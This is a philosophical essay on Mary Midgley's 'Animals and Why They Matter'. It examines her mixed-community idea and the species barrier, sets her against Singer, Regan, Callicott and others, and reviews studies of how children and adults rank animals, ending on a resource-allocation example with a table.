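# Mary Midgley's Animals and Why They Matter and the idea of the mixed community

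## The book and its argument against an absolute species barrier

Mary Midgley (1919–2018) was a British moral philosopher who wrote for the general public at least as much as for her colleagues. She had three children and published her first book, *Beast and Man*, at 59. According to Robson's *Woman, mother, philosopher*, she also served for ten years on the animal experimentation committee of the RSPCA, the British animal welfare charity, and chaired the committee for a time.

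Penguin published *Animals and Why They Matter* in 1983. *The Works of Mary Midgley* (Kidd, 2015) lists its subtitle as *A Journey Around the Species Barrier*. The species barrier is the line between humans and other animals, which some people take as the limit of moral concern. Midgley thought the line was real but denied that moral concern stops there. The book is short (158 pages in the 1983 American edition), and much of it argues against the reasons people give for leaving animals out of morality. The tenth of its thirteen chapters introduces her main constructive idea, the mixed community, in which humans and other animals live together and respond to one another.

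Midgley joined a debate that was about ten years old. Academic philosophers had hardly discussed the ethics of animals before 1973, when the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published an essay called "Animal Liberation" in *The New York Review of Books*. In his book *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer argued at length that similar interests deserve equal weight whatever the species of the being that has them. Tom Regan, an American, argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that every "subject-of-a-life", meaning a being with beliefs, desires, memory and a welfare of its own, has equal inherent value and therefore a right to respectful treatment. R. G. Frey, an American teaching in Liverpool, took the opposite side, arguing that a creature without language has no beliefs, a creature without beliefs has no interests, and a creature without interests has no rights. Singer surveyed the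 debate since 1973 in a 1985 article for *The New York Review of Books*, which includes a searching review of Midgley's book.

Much of this debate concerns moral status, which a being has if its treatment matters for its own sake. If a dog has moral status, someone who kicks it wrongs the dog and not only its owner. "Speciesism" means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Lori Gruen and Susana Monsó, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* (2024), trace the word to Richard Ryder, who coined it while campaigning in Oxford in the 1970s. Singer made it famous by comparing speciesism with racism. The moral circle is the set of beings to whom people give moral concern, and it can widen from family and tribe to all of humanity and then to animals. Cooper (2020), in *'Removing the Barriers'*, treats this picture as the standard one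 in animal ethics, where philosophers usually credit reason with the widening. Midgley distrusted both the picture and the idea that reason deserves all the credit.

### Absolute and relative dismissal

Midgley calls the view that animals do not matter morally at all "absolute dismissal". Her examples include Descartes and Spinoza. McElwain (2016), in *The Mixed Community*, adds that people who hold the view seldom argue for it, because they think it obvious. He describes it as the belief that animals are equivalent to machines. This description fits Descartes, who held that animals lack souls and reason, but it fits Spinoza badly, so the two philosophers need different answers. In the *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza granted that animals feel but denied that their feelings limit how we may use them, since their nature is unlike ours. He attributed objections to slaughter to womanish pity.

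The answer to Descartes is mostly factual. As Blumenau remarks in *Animal Passions*, his 1995 review of the book, any farmer or hunter could have told Descartes that dealing with an animal is nothing like dealing with a machine. By the 1980s few philosophers believed in animal machines, but several, including Frey and the Oxford philosopher Stuart Hampshire, still held that creatures without language cannot think. Hampshire held that such creatures have no concepts. Midgley replied that we recognise fear or hope in a dog, as in another person, through abilities to express and interpret feeling that are far older than words. The words for hope and fear came later and depend on those abilities, so a creature does not need the words to have the feelings. This argument works well for hopes and fears that show in behaviour, but less well for thoughts such as a plan for next year, which might need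 language. An animal can still matter without making such plans.

Spinoza had already accepted facts of this kind, so they do not count against his view. Nor do they refute a scientist in Midgley's first chapter who, when asked whether sentient animals should count morally at all, answered "why should they?" One attempt to justify that answer is Thomas Hobbes's contract theory, which holds that obligations are mutual and arise from an agreement. Animals cannot make agreements, so on this theory we owe them nothing. But babies and people with severe mental disabilities cannot make agreements either, and almost nobody concludes that we owe them nothing. Midgley held that contracts are not the only source of obligation. Blumenau reports that she drew on David Hume, for whom the duties of humanity reach well beyond the civil law and are just as binding.

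Midgley also looked at earlier exclusions that had seemed obvious to the people who made them. Athenians proud of their civic equality, and Americans who declared that all men are created equal, assumed without much thought that this equality did not extend to slaves. The Chartists, who campaigned for votes for all men in nineteenth-century Britain, either forgot about women or found excuses for leaving them out. Midgley describes such excluded groups as being in "outer darkness". This history shows that the feeling that an exclusion is obvious is poor evidence for it, and the absolute dismissal of animals has mostly rested on that feeling. It does not prove that the line around humanity is also a mistake, since people who were wrong about slaves could still be right about animals.

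Relative dismissal is the more common view and is harder to answer. Its supporters agree that animals matter but put them "at the end of the queue", behind every human need. Human needs never run out, so in practice people may never attend to the needs of animals.

Midgley's main reply is the title of her second chapter, "Competition is real but limited". A queue makes sense only if helping animals regularly means failing humans, and often it does not. For example, people get less food from livestock fed on grain than they would from eating the grain themselves. Where there is a real conflict, she thought its size should count. A farming community may defend its crops against locusts, but Midgley would not let a small human gain justify great suffering. Blumenau applies her principle to battery farming, where the hens' misery should be weighed against the advantage of cheaper food.

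Midgley also thought that putting animals last in the queue rested on a mistaken idea of compassion, as a scarce fluid that people must save for the most deserving cases. She thought compassion was "a habit or power of the mind, which grows and develops with use", as intelligence does. This is plausible for sympathy, but money, land and research time do not grow with use. A hospital board deciding whether to pay for an alternative to animal testing has to take the money from something else. Her point removes one reason for putting animals last, but it doesn't make scarce resources any easier to allocate.

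In his *Review of Mary Midgley's Animals and Why They Matter* (1986), published in the journal *Between the Species*, the American philosopher Donald VanDeVeer was troubled that the book gave no explicit directions on how far reform should go. Midgley replied in a letter to the journal that she had taken away the usual intellectual justifications, and each reader now had to consider how to manage without them. One reader had told her that the book forced him to change his life, and he was now an organic farmer in the Hebrides. She thought it pointless to ask how far to go in removing an evil when the work had barely started, and compared the question to asking whether we ought to abolish all prisons.

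That is a fair answer to a demand for a complete programme, but a weaker one for someone who has to vote next week on a particular experiment. Even Blumenau, a sympathetic reader, had to guess that Midgley might accept animal experiments in the search for a cancer cure but reject them for a new cosmetic.

### Feeling, rights and equality

People who object to the treatment of animals often hear that they are being emotional. Midgley thought this accusation rested on a bad theory of the mind, which separates reason from feeling and treats feeling as an obstacle to serious thought. McElwain explains that she traced this theory to the Enlightenment, when setting reason against prejudice had served a good purpose. Later philosophers made reason a requirement for moral consideration, which excluded animals.

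Midgley held that feeling and thought are parts of one process. People normally register that something is serious by feeling alarm or disgust, and someone who watched a dog burn and felt nothing would not be seeing the situation more clearly. Feelings can still go wrong, and the fault then lies, she wrote, in "the absence of thought, or in the unsuitability of feeling to thought". An emotion can therefore be judged by whether it fits the facts. Terror of a harmless spider does not fit them, while distress at an injured animal usually does. She also disagreed with the emotivists, philosophers who held that moral judgements only express emotion, because they cut feelings off from the thoughts that belong with them. Her account provides the missing answer to Spinoza, since calling pity womanish is a comment on who feels it and leaves open whether the pity is right.

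Midgley also distrusted the vocabulary of theories built on reason alone. She called the word "right" a "really desperate" one and said it had caused problems long before anyone applied it to animals. Lawyers use it precisely, because a legal right comes with courts, remedies and known holders, but most of these are missing when moralists use the word. When somebody says that animals have rights, or that they have none, it is hard to tell what follows for a particular hen. Midgley made the remark while answering people who argue that animals have no rights and that we may therefore treat them as we like. Singer noticed that it also counts against the other side. If the word is too unclear to support that inference, it is also too unclear to support Regan's case for abolishing animal experiments. Midgley's criticism is weaker against Regan than against slogans, however, because he could reply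 that he spent a long book saying who holds the right and what it forbids.

Midgley's objection to "equality" is that it is "a tool for rectifying injustices within a group" and no use for widening the group. A complaint of unequal treatment compares two members of a group, and it persuades only people who already accept both as members. The Athenian democrat who kept slaves was not inconsistent by his own standards, because he had never counted them as members. Bonnie Steinbock, in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* (1978), cites a supporting remark by the philosopher Bernard Williams that the only respect in which all men are equal is that they are all equally men.

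Singer has a good answer. His principle concerns interests, and anything that can suffer has interests, so the capacity to suffer determines who belongs to the group, and no prior decision about membership is needed. Some history also counts against Midgley. Abolitionists and suffragists quoted "all men are created equal" against the people who had excluded slaves and women, and it helped. She could say that it helped because their opponents already half knew that slaves and women were human beings like themselves, and argument made them recognize it. With animals, people would already have to half know that they are fellow creatures of some kind. The scientist who asks "why should they?" doesn't, so he can understand Singer's principle and still decline to apply it to mice.

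Cooper also points out that when people focus only on justice and rights, mercy and compassion start to look like matters of taste, and cruelty like an error of logic. Midgley thought that a man who torments a cat is cruel, regardless of what he thinks about consistency.

VanDeVeer's other worry was that Midgley would not take sides between utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, and defenders of rights. Midgley replied that the contest was a mistake. In her account, the first utilitarians were reformers working on problems such as punishment, where consequences mattered a great deal, and they turned a good point into a universal test. Their opponents then exaggerated the opposite point. Morality has many aspects, she wrote, and talk of rights and talk of consequences each have their place. This is sensible, but the two approaches sometimes conflict. Singer imagines an experiment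 that would painlessly kill one animal and lead to a cure for every cancer. He would allow it, and on his reading Regan would forbid it. A person who respects both approaches still has to choose, and Midgley offers judgement rather than a rule for doing so.

### Species, race and the burning building

Midgley agreed with Singer that people exaggerate the species barrier. She did not agree that paying attention to species is a prejudice like racism. Her case has five steps:

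1. Animals of different kinds need different things, so nobody can work out how to treat an animal well without knowing its species.
2. Nobody needs to know a human being's race for that purpose. Where race seems to matter, the real difference is one of culture.
3. Distinguishing between species is therefore not a prejudice in itself, and the analogy between speciesism and racism fails in part.
4. Attachment to one's own kind is natural, as attachment to one's own children is.
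5. That attachment can be resisted, and other claims can outweigh it.

She concluded that species makes a moral difference without marking the edge of moral concern.

Animals of different species plainly have different needs. A life that suits a hamster would be misery for a wolf. Woolfe (2018), in *Is Speciesism Like Racism*, quotes Midgley saying that knowledge of an animal's species "is absolutely essential" to deciding how to treat it. Midgley thought that ignoring such differences was patronising, because it treats particular creatures with their own ways of living as samples of animal life in general. She did not reject the word "speciesism" outright. She thought it was fair to use against hypocrites, and had in mind the male revolutionaries of her day, who denounced oppression while women typed their manifestos, and who cheerfully ate factory-farmed pork and chicken.

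Singer, in The New York Review of Books, accepted the claim about needs and asked what follows from it. Midgley herself had pointed out that sex differs from race in that there are many reasons one may need to know a person's sex. Yet "sexism" is still a good name for giving women's interests less consideration because they are women, and "speciesism" can be an equally good name for giving a pig's interests less consideration because it is a pig. Suppose an experiment would hurt a pig and a human equally, with no other difference in the consequences. Knowing the pig's species helps us find out what hurts it, but gives us no reason to count its pain for less.

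Singer is right on this point, and Midgley had half conceded it by noting that his view never required identical treatment for all animals. Equal consideration even depends on her premise, because nobody can weigh a hen's interests without knowing what hens need. Her argument remains useful as a warning about method, since a reformer who knows only that animals suffer, and nothing about how hens or wolves live, will help them badly. It does not show that similar interests may receive unequal weight.

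Midgley suggested that preferring humans to other animals in an emergency may be natural in a similar way to parents' attachment to their own children. If a building is on fire and our children are inside with others, we try to save our own first, and few people would ask us to apologise for it. If the preference for humans is similar, perhaps it needs no more justification than a parent's preference does. But Midgley argued that it is not irresistible, since friendships cross species lines even among wild animals. She cited a young chimpanzee, observed by the primatologist Jane Goodall, that had a young baboon for a playmate.

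Singer used that concession against her. If we can resist a preference, he argued, we can ask whether we ought to, and calling it natural does not answer the question. "Our own" can also refer to many different groups, and racists have long used the phrase. Midgley had tried to block the comparison with racism by saying that preference for one's race comes from culture, while preference for one's species presumably comes from evolution. Singer doubted this and thought it would make no difference even if true, since evolution may have left us with many inclinations that we should resist.

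Some later evidence supports his doubt. In *As mass extinctions loom these philosophers could help us rediscover our place*, Mac Cumhaill and Wiseman describe a study in which children condemned cruelty to hamsters as readily as cruelty to other children, and thought pigs deserved as much kindness as dogs and cats. They infer that the adult ranking, with humans at the top and pets above farm animals, is not innate. The study does not settle what people would do in Midgley's example, because judging cruelty is a different task from choosing whom to pull out of a fire. But it weakens the idea that the whole ranking comes from evolution, and it fits her more general belief that the barrier is lower than adults suppose.

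The burning building example also gives relative dismissers less support than they would like. A father may rescue his own daughter before a neighbour's, but he may not experiment on the neighbour's daughter to cure his own, or keep her in a cage to save money. He may favour his own child when he cannot save everybody, but this gives him no general permission to harm others. Battery farming and cosmetic testing are not rescues, so even if Midgley is right that we may save the human first, the practices she most objected to still have no defence, and Singer agrees with her about them.

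They disagree about whether a bond can give us a reason to favour someone beyond the interests at stake. Most people think it can, at least for parents. But the bond between a parent and a child comes from a shared life, which species membership does not guarantee. People never meet most other humans, but many live with a dog. Singer observed that many people feel closer to some animals than to most humans. If living together makes partiality reasonable, the example of the burning building gives Midgley less help with the species barrier than she hoped, and some animals will have a special claim on us.

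## The mixed community and what it is meant to prove

Humans and animals form a mixed community in Midgley's sense only if they respond to one another as well as share a place. A sheepdog belongs to the shepherd's community because the two attend to each other, while the moths in his wardrobe only share his home. In 2011 Midgley described a community as "a genuine unity of beings which are important to each other", a line that heads the post *Central to thinking about animals is the idea of community*. A plough cannot be a member, however important it is to a farmer, because nothing is important to it.

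Midgley never numbered the steps of her argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. All human communities have included animals. (Historical)
2. People managed to tame animals because both sides were social. The animals formed bonds with the individuals who tamed them, understood their signals and learned to obey them. (Historical)
3. Such dealings work only if the animals have moods and feelings that people can partly understand. (About knowledge of minds)
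4. The animals are therefore subjects and not objects. (About knowledge of minds)
5. Subjects who share our life have social claims on us. A social claim is one that people make on behalf of a conscious member of a community. (Moral)

The history is the least controversial part of Midgley's argument. She called the ability to draw in other creatures and live with them one of the "special powers and graces of our species", and noted that no other animal does this on a similar scale. But her account of taming does not cover every creature people keep. Beekeepers and silk farmers have kept insects for thousands of years without forming a bond with any of them. The account fits dogs, horses, cattle and elephants, and her argument is strongest for animals like these.

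### How people know what animals feel

Midgley argued against the behaviourists, psychologists who held that science should study only observable behaviour. She described them as believing that animals' feelings are hidden from us, cannot concern us and may not even exist. She replied that a mahout, or elephant driver, who decided it was mere speculation whether his elephant was angry, suspicious or pleased would soon be out of a job or dead. Cooper reports that she called such doubts "ritual scepticism". She observed that even the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen seemed to feel obliged to express them in the prefaces to his books, but dropped them when he recorded what animals did.

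A behaviourist could reply that the mahout's survival shows only that he predicts well. Sailors who correctly read an "angry" sea also live longer, though the sea feels nothing. To answer this, Midgley needs all three of her grounds for attributing feelings to animals, which are also our grounds for attributing them to other people. Animals behave in patterns we can recognise, their nervous systems resemble ours, and people have long dealt with them successfully by treating them as subjects. According to *Midgley at the Intersection of Animal and Environmental Ethics* (McElwain 2018), that history goes back well beyond domestication. Unlike the sea, an elephant has a nervous system with a large brain, learns to obey a particular driver, and interprets his behaviour while he interprets its own.

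The three grounds support some cases better than others. An octopus behaves in ways that look curious or alarmed, but its nervous system is very unlike ours and people have hardly any history of living with octopuses. Midgley accepted that we sometimes misread animals and sometimes fail to read them at all. She did not think this was a reason to say nothing, since we misread people too.

Midgley also found evidence in the mistreatment of animals. Someone who kicks a dog in a temper wants it to feel the kick, because "there is very little comfort in working off ill-temper on a cushion". Cruelty therefore involves a belief that the animal can suffer. So does much profitable use, since a carter who cannot tell when his horse is frightened or exhausted will not get much work out of it. Midgley wrote that "exploitation requires sympathy", using "sympathy" to mean the ability to grasp what another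 creature feels rather than a wish to be kind to it.

This is evidence about what people believe, and they could be wrong, since people sometimes kick cushions and cars too. It is still awkward for anyone who says that animals are machines and then loses his temper with one. It also fits older kinds of exploitation better than modern ones. Nobody running a battery farm needs to know how a particular hen feels, and Midgley noticed that people in such trades use language that hides the animal, such as calling a chicken "a very efficient converting machine". McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022), in *The Development of Speciesism*, cite research suggesting that people think an animal has less of a mind when they class it as food.

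Critics usually object that this is anthropomorphism, the mistake of describing animals in terms that apply only to humans. Midgley replied that the objection wrongly assumes people invented words such as "angry" and "frightened" to describe one another and only later stretched them to cover animals. If language grew up in a community that already included animals, speakers would have used these words from the start for any creature whose moods mattered to them, and "no leap is needed". On this view, anthropomorphism is a mistake only when the description is wrong. A zoo visitor who takes a chimpanzee's bared teeth for a cheerful grin makes this mistake, because the chimpanzee is often afraid and could rightly be described that way.

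Nobody has a record of how the first words for moods arose, so Midgley's history is a conjecture, though a reasonable one. If she is right, someone who calls a dog frightened no longer bears the burden of proof. But people probably called storms angry very early too, so whether the dog is frightened still depends on the three grounds.

### The wire fence and the evidence from children

Midgley compared the species barrier to a tall wire fence. An adult in formal dress on official business cannot get past it, but near the ground it is full of holes, and the young of humans and other species "scurry through it all the time". Because everyone starts life as a child, she thought, hardly anyone really "sees the social world as an exclusively human one". She held that a liking for animals is innate, like a liking for song and dance, and that humans keep an unusual amount of childish curiosity into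 adult life. In her view, adults who lose interest in animals have shut out something they were open to as children.

She had watched her own children grow up among animals, but she had no experiments to go on. Psychologists have since run several. The study that Mac Cumhaill and Wiseman describe without naming is probably the one by McGuire, Palmer and Faber. They recruited 479 people in Britain: 119 children with an average age of 10, 181 students aged 18 to 21, and 179 adults aged 29 to 59. Among other things they asked how well humans should treat various animals and other humans, on a scale from 1 (not well at all) to 5 (extremely well). The averages were:

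| How well should humans treat... | Children | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| other humans? | 4.47 | 4.62 | 4.58 |
| dogs? | 4.64 | 4.60 | 4.58 |
| pigs? | 4.49 | 3.97 | 4.17 |

The children placed pigs level with humans, while the students and adults placed them clearly lower. When asked to sort pictures of farm animals, the children split almost evenly between "food" (56) and "pet" (53), while the adults chose "food" by 132 to 32. The children also scored lower (2.03) on a seven-point questionnaire about speciesism than the students (2.56) and the adults (2.42).

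The popular version simplifies these results. The children rated dogs above pigs by a small but statistically significant margin, although McGuire and colleagues write in their discussion that children saw no difference. The children also placed chimpanzees above pigs, and pigs above rats. So ten-year-olds do rank animals, but less steeply than adults do. The researchers did not ask how cruelty to hamsters compares with cruelty to children; hamsters appeared only among the pictures that participants sorted.

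Unlike questions about how well to treat a pig, the dilemmas in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021) made people choose between saving humans and saving animals. The 622 participants were adults and children aged 5 to 9. Many of the children valued one dog's life as much as one human's, and most would save ten pigs rather than one person. Almost all the adults would save one person rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. Paruzel-Czachura (2024) found a similar gap between children and adults in Poland when the animals were monkeys.

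Children might give this answer because species matters less to them, or because they care less than adults do about intelligence. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations with two experiments. The first included 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and the second included 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. The children were aged 6 to 10. Everyone heard a story about a magical snowfall that had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so, but left them all equally able to feel pain. They were then asked to choose which of two sinking boats to save. The researchers scored a choice for the person as −1, a choice for the monkey as 1 and "cannot decide" as 0.

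When the person and the monkey were equally clever, adults still favoured the human much more strongly than children did. American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14, while the Spanish averages were −0.60 and −0.18. But when the Spanish participants had to choose between one person and five monkeys, the difference between children and adults was no longer significant, which Caviola and colleagues find hard to interpret. They also warn that the dilemmas were hypothetical and that all the participants lived in Western countries.

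The experiments support Midgley's view that the species barrier is weaker for children. They give less support to the idea that children have to learn to see the barrier at all. Five-year-olds have already heard a great deal about which animals people eat, and a preference that appears late may come from growing up as well as from teaching. The researchers also compared different people of different ages, so part of the gap could be between generations. The British results give some unexpected support to her claim that adults still half see the social world as mixed, because adults gave dogs exactly the same average rating as humans. Since dogs live in people's houses while pigs mostly live out of sight, this is what one would expect if people extend good treatment to the animals in their own community. However, the adults in Wilks and colleagues' study would still have saved humans from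 drowning over dogs.

Even a clear difference between children and adults would not show who is right. Midgley disagreed with people who regard indifference to animals as a sign of maturity, remarking that "increasing callousness is, on the whole, rather a bad sign". That is fair, but children are not reliable guides either. When the Spanish participants chose between saving one clever person and saving five less clever ones, the adults clearly tended to choose the five, while the children showed no significant preference.

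### From living together to duty

Wilks and her colleagues suggested that children who see people using animals, for example on farms, might rank humans above animals earlier than other children do, as the Association for Psychological Science reported. None of the studies above seems to have tested this, but it points to a difficulty in the last step of Midgley's argument. A farm is a clear case of a mixed community, and its members include animals that the others are going to eat. If exploitation requires sympathy, then people can understand an animal very well and use that understanding to get more out of it, so something further is needed to turn the relationship into a duty.

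Callicott (2023), in *Solidarity with Animals*, suggests that humans and farm animals have an implicit contract. He argues that protection from predators, hunger and bad weather, followed by a quick and painless death, "might not be such a bad deal" for the animal, and that industrial farming betrays this contract. The idea explains why a battery farm seems worse than a traditional one. But it is a weak basis for killing animals, because humans invented the contract and the animals never agreed to it and could not have refused. Midgley had also already argued against Hobbes that our obligations do not all come from contracts.

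Dependence better explains why living with an animal creates special duties. A farmer who fences in a cow has taken away her chance to find her own food and water, so he has to provide them. He does not have the same duty to the deer in the next wood. But dependence can't be the whole explanation. A pot plant depends on its owner at least as completely as a cow does, and few people think the owner wrongs the plant by forgetting to water it. Dependence adds to what we owe a creature only if the creature already matters, as the cow does because she can suffer thirst.

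Human cases support the same conclusion. A slave in an Athenian household lived with the family, often for decades, and they understood each other. The owner's wrong did not depend on that shared life, because enslaving a stranger would also have been wrong. But living together made it harder for the owner to pretend he did not know what he was doing.

Commentators disagree about how much of this Midgley would accept. In a short introduction to animal rights from 2002, the American philosopher David DeGrazia attributes to her a theory of moral status "grounded in relationships with people" and not in features of the animals themselves. Cooper, who quotes this remark, thinks it is mistaken because Midgley has no theory of moral status at all. A good owner looks after her dog without first working out that it has some property that entitles it to care, and in Cooper's view Midgley's moral concern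 for animals "is not grounded in anything".

DeGrazia's reading has consequences that Midgley did not accept, though it fits her central idea of a community with animals as fellow members. In their 2021 chapter *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Joseph Millum give a painting as an example of something without moral status, since nobody wrongs a painting by destroying it. If moral status came from relationships with people, a stray dog that nobody knew would lack it too. But Midgley defines social claims by reference to consciousness. According to McElwain, she thought that even our duties to very small or distant animals can have "a social element of response to consciousness". She also called nearness a real and important factor in morality, but not the only one or the highest.

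Her text supports Cooper better, at least on whether she had a theory. She wrote in the 1983 book that moral theories offering a simple formula for ranking claims "can only deceive us", so it would be odd if she had then offered one. But Cooper goes too far when he says that her concern is not grounded in anything. His own best evidence is a passage from a 2008 essay about people who come across a flotilla of ducklings. Most of them, she says, will simply see that things matter to the ducklings, and that it therefore matters how we treat them. They may see this without an argument, but what they see is a fact about the ducklings, which would be true even if nobody saw them.

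On this reading, the idea of the mixed community explains how people come to know that animals are subjects, and why they owe particular things to the animals they live with, but not why a subject's suffering should count in the first place. Suppose the scientist who asked "why should they?" about sentient animals keeps a dog. Midgley could point out that he comforts the dog when it is frightened, and that the mice in his laboratory have similar nervous systems and show fear in ways he can recognise. He could answer that the dog is his and the mice are not. She would think he was refusing to see something plain, but she has no further argument that would make him see it.

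## Overlapping claims instead of an expanding circle

People use the picture of a moral circle to assert two things, and Midgley objected to both. The first is that, historically, concern began in the family and spread to the tribe, the nation, all of humanity and finally animals. The second is a ranking, in which those nearest the centre have the strongest claims and those further out have to wait. Someone can accept one without the other. Singer told the history at length in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), but he does not think that being further out makes anyone's interests count for less. A man who puts his family first may have no views on the history.

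### Animals who were inside from the start

If human communities have always included animals, then animals were not the last to receive moral concern. Setting out Midgley's objection, Cooper writes that people in some totemic and nomadic societies had duties to the tribe's bear or eagle that they did not have to humans from another tribe. Concern for those animals came before concern for foreigners, and Cooper calls the idea that moral concern expanded steadily outward "a historical nonsense".

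That claim is too strong, because people can live inside a community without receiving its concern, as slaves in Athenian households did. Duties to a totemic bear may also have been duties to an ancestor or a spirit, and may have done little to help actual bears. Midgley thought that concern had recently widened. In *Beasts Versus the Biosphere?* (1992) she described "a real moral shift" against the cruel use of animals. She added that industry had built its new ways of exploiting them before the shift came, and that vested interests now protected those methods. A circle that only grows is a poor picture of this history, in which a great many hens had gone into cages before more people came to care about them.

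Her objection is stronger against the usual explanation of how concern spreads, in which people notice that outsiders resemble insiders in some relevant way and must then include them to be consistent. Cooper imagines a hunter-gatherer who starts to treat wolves with the respect he has long had for bears. He already knew that wolves feel pain, but now he includes them in practices he used to keep for bears. This account is plausible for wolves but doesn't cover every case. Hardly anyone shares a life with lobsters or crabs, yet British law recognised them as sentient in 2022 after a government-commissioned review of the scientific evidence.

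### Nearness

Midgley's book includes a diagram of concentric circles. According to Blumenau, it runs from the family through the tribe, the nation and the human species to other animals, and illustrates how people's concern tends to weaken with distance. She accepted this as a description of human psychology, and also thought that nearness gives people real moral reasons. But she denied that the moral universe is a system "in which inner claims must always prevail over outer ones". A father may go to his daughter's birthday party instead of visiting a stranger in hospital, but if he passes a stranger drowning on the way, he should stop to help, even if it makes him late.

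McElwain reports Midgley's warning that people who exaggerate nearness can fall into a form of egoism. This can happen because each person's circles have that person at the centre.

Midgley recognised claims based on kinship and fellowship, but also on gratitude, special need, special responsibility, admiration and wonder. Many of these have little to do with distance. A retired police horse may have a claim to gratitude from the people of a city who have never met it. A driver who injures a fox has a special responsibility for it, even though he had no earlier connection with it. Midgley suggested mapping how such claims overlap, but she did not expect the map to "fix priorities". Sometimes a "relatively isolated" claim would take priority.

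The ranking also draws support from the idea that any feeling a woman has for hens must leave less for her children. Midgley again answers that compassion grows with use. She called such powers "magic fluids which increase with pouring".

Midgley still wanted moral concern to widen. In *Mary Midgley, Persons and The Moral Community*, Mackintosh praises her for urging people to expand their moral circle, but also blames concentric-circle models for an "us-and-them" mentality. The two remarks are compatible if expanding the circle only means that more beings should count. Midgley objected to the single centre and the fixed order of precedence, and Mackintosh accordingly prefers to speak of many overlapping moral communities.

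### Forests, swarms and species

A forest is hard to place on the diagram. It feels nothing, so nobody can owe it relief from pain, and putting it outside the hens would wrongly suggest that it has a weaker claim of the same kind as theirs. Midgley therefore distinguished social claims from ecological claims, which people make on behalf of things that are not conscious, such as forests, species and the biosphere. She thought both kinds were important and that an ecological claim could outweigh a social one.

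Some cases involve both social and ecological claims. Midgley's examples are swarms of very small or distant animals, and whole species. She thought our duties to them resemble our duties to plants in many ways, but may also include some response to consciousness. Suppose only a hundred voles of a species are left. Losing the species would be an ecological matter, because a species has no feelings, but each vole's hunger is a social matter and would be even if there were ten million others.

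The two kinds of claim can also conflict. Midgley considered what to do when deer, elephants or rabbits multiply until they are destroying the plants they live on. Shooting some of them protects the forest and the animals that would otherwise starve, but it does nothing for the ones that are shot. She thought contraception might be possible for a small herd of elephants, though keepers would have to call them in regularly for dosing, which would more or less domesticate them. For mice and rabbits she thought it hopeless. Where the only alternative was damage on the scale of a forest turning into desert, she accepted culling but still called it an evil in itself.

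### Callicott's two communities

Callicott had once thought that concern for animals and the environment could not be reconciled. In a 1980 essay he argued that animal liberationists care about individual animals, while environmentalists care about species and ecosystems, which individual animals sometimes damage. He scornfully called farm animals "living artifacts" and compared talk of their natural behaviour to talk of the natural behaviour of tables and chairs.

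By 1988 Callicott had changed his mind, and in "Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Back Together Again" he reconciled the two sides by combining Midgley's mixed community with the biotic community of Aldo Leopold, the American conservationist who wrote *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). Leopold had included soils, waters, plants and animals in one community, and judged actions by whether they tend to preserve its "integrity, stability, and beauty". In Callicott's combined theory, domestic animals belong to the mixed community and wild animals to the biotic one, and people's duties to an animal depend on its community and its place there.

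On this theory, pets are "surrogate family members", and their owners owe them things that nobody owes a barnyard animal. Farmers may work their animals and slaughter them for food, provided they respect the unspoken contract between humans and livestock, an idea Callicott still defended in 2023. Factory farming breaks this contract because it treats the animals as machines. Duties concerning wild animals come from ecology instead. The theory is attractive because it explains why a farmer must feed his hens through the winter but need not feed the pheasants in the wood, and why a conservationist may shoot goats that are stripping an island bare.

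McElwain replied in 2018 that Callicott had oversimplified Midgley. Feral cats, city pigeons and working elephants fall somewhere between domestic animals like the lapdog and wild ones like the whale, and their position can change with circumstances. When McElwain interviewed Midgley in 2012, she said that nobody should look at a wolf, classify it as wild and decline to get involved. McElwain also argued that Callicott still put the whole before the individual, while Midgley thought concern for each was inseparable from concern for the other.

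Midgley also did not want a unified theory, and in 1992 she dismissed the search for one principle behind all our aims with the remark "Maybe God can see one, but certainly we cannot".

McElwain is right about what Midgley thought, but his correction makes membership in the mixed community less useful for explaining duties. Callicott could use membership to explain why the hens have a claim to winter feed and the pheasants do not. If the mixed community shades gradually into the wild, the farmer's duty has to rest on something more specific, such as his having shut the hens in. *Chase, Grab and Release*, an essay on Midgley's concept, treats the mixed community as largely descriptive, a reminder that humans have always lived with other animals. This modest reading suits Midgley, who refused to build a system, better than Callicott's does.

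### Membership as one ground among several

The American philosopher Mary Anne Warren found a more limited use for the idea. Her book *Moral Status* (1997) argues that no single property decides whether a being has moral status. She proposes seven principles, including ones on respect for life, the avoidance of cruelty, human rights and the importance of some organisms to their ecosystems. The sixth, the Interspecific Principle, concerns mixed communities. Within the limits of the first five, it gives their non-human members "a stronger moral status than could be based upon their intrinsic properties alone".

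The word "stronger" implies that a dog already has some status because it can suffer, and that joining a household adds to it. A stray still has the status that comes from being able to suffer. Warren combines a property-based approach, which looks at a being's own features, with a relational approach, which looks at how it stands to others. This avoids the difficulty with DeGrazia's reading of Midgley, on which an unknown stray would have no status at all.

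In *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*, Lovering (2004) objects to Warren's argument, elsewhere in her book, that people may grant moral status partly because granting it serves human ends. He argues that a racist could then grant full status only to white people because that serves his own ends. Lovering considers the reply that status based on a being's own properties comes first, and that no relational consideration may override it. The Interspecific Principle includes a similar safeguard. A village may favour its own dogs, but it may not treat other dogs cruelly or ignore the rights of people from the next village.

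But her principle does not specify how much stronger a member's status is, which matters to anyone who has to choose between animals.

### A cat, a stray dog and sixty hens

Suppose a woman has $600 to spare and can spend it in only one of three ways. Her cat has diseased teeth that will hurt for a year unless a vet removes them. A stray dog she has found has a broken leg that will hurt for three months without surgery. The owner of a battery shed will accept $600 to let sixty hens live outside their cages for a year, and will leave the cages empty. Assume that nobody else will pay, each plan is certain to work, all the animals can suffer, and none will die sooner because she chose a different plan.

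| Use of the money | Animals helped | Months of relief for each | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat's teeth | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| The dog's leg | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The hens' cages | 60 | 12 | 720 |

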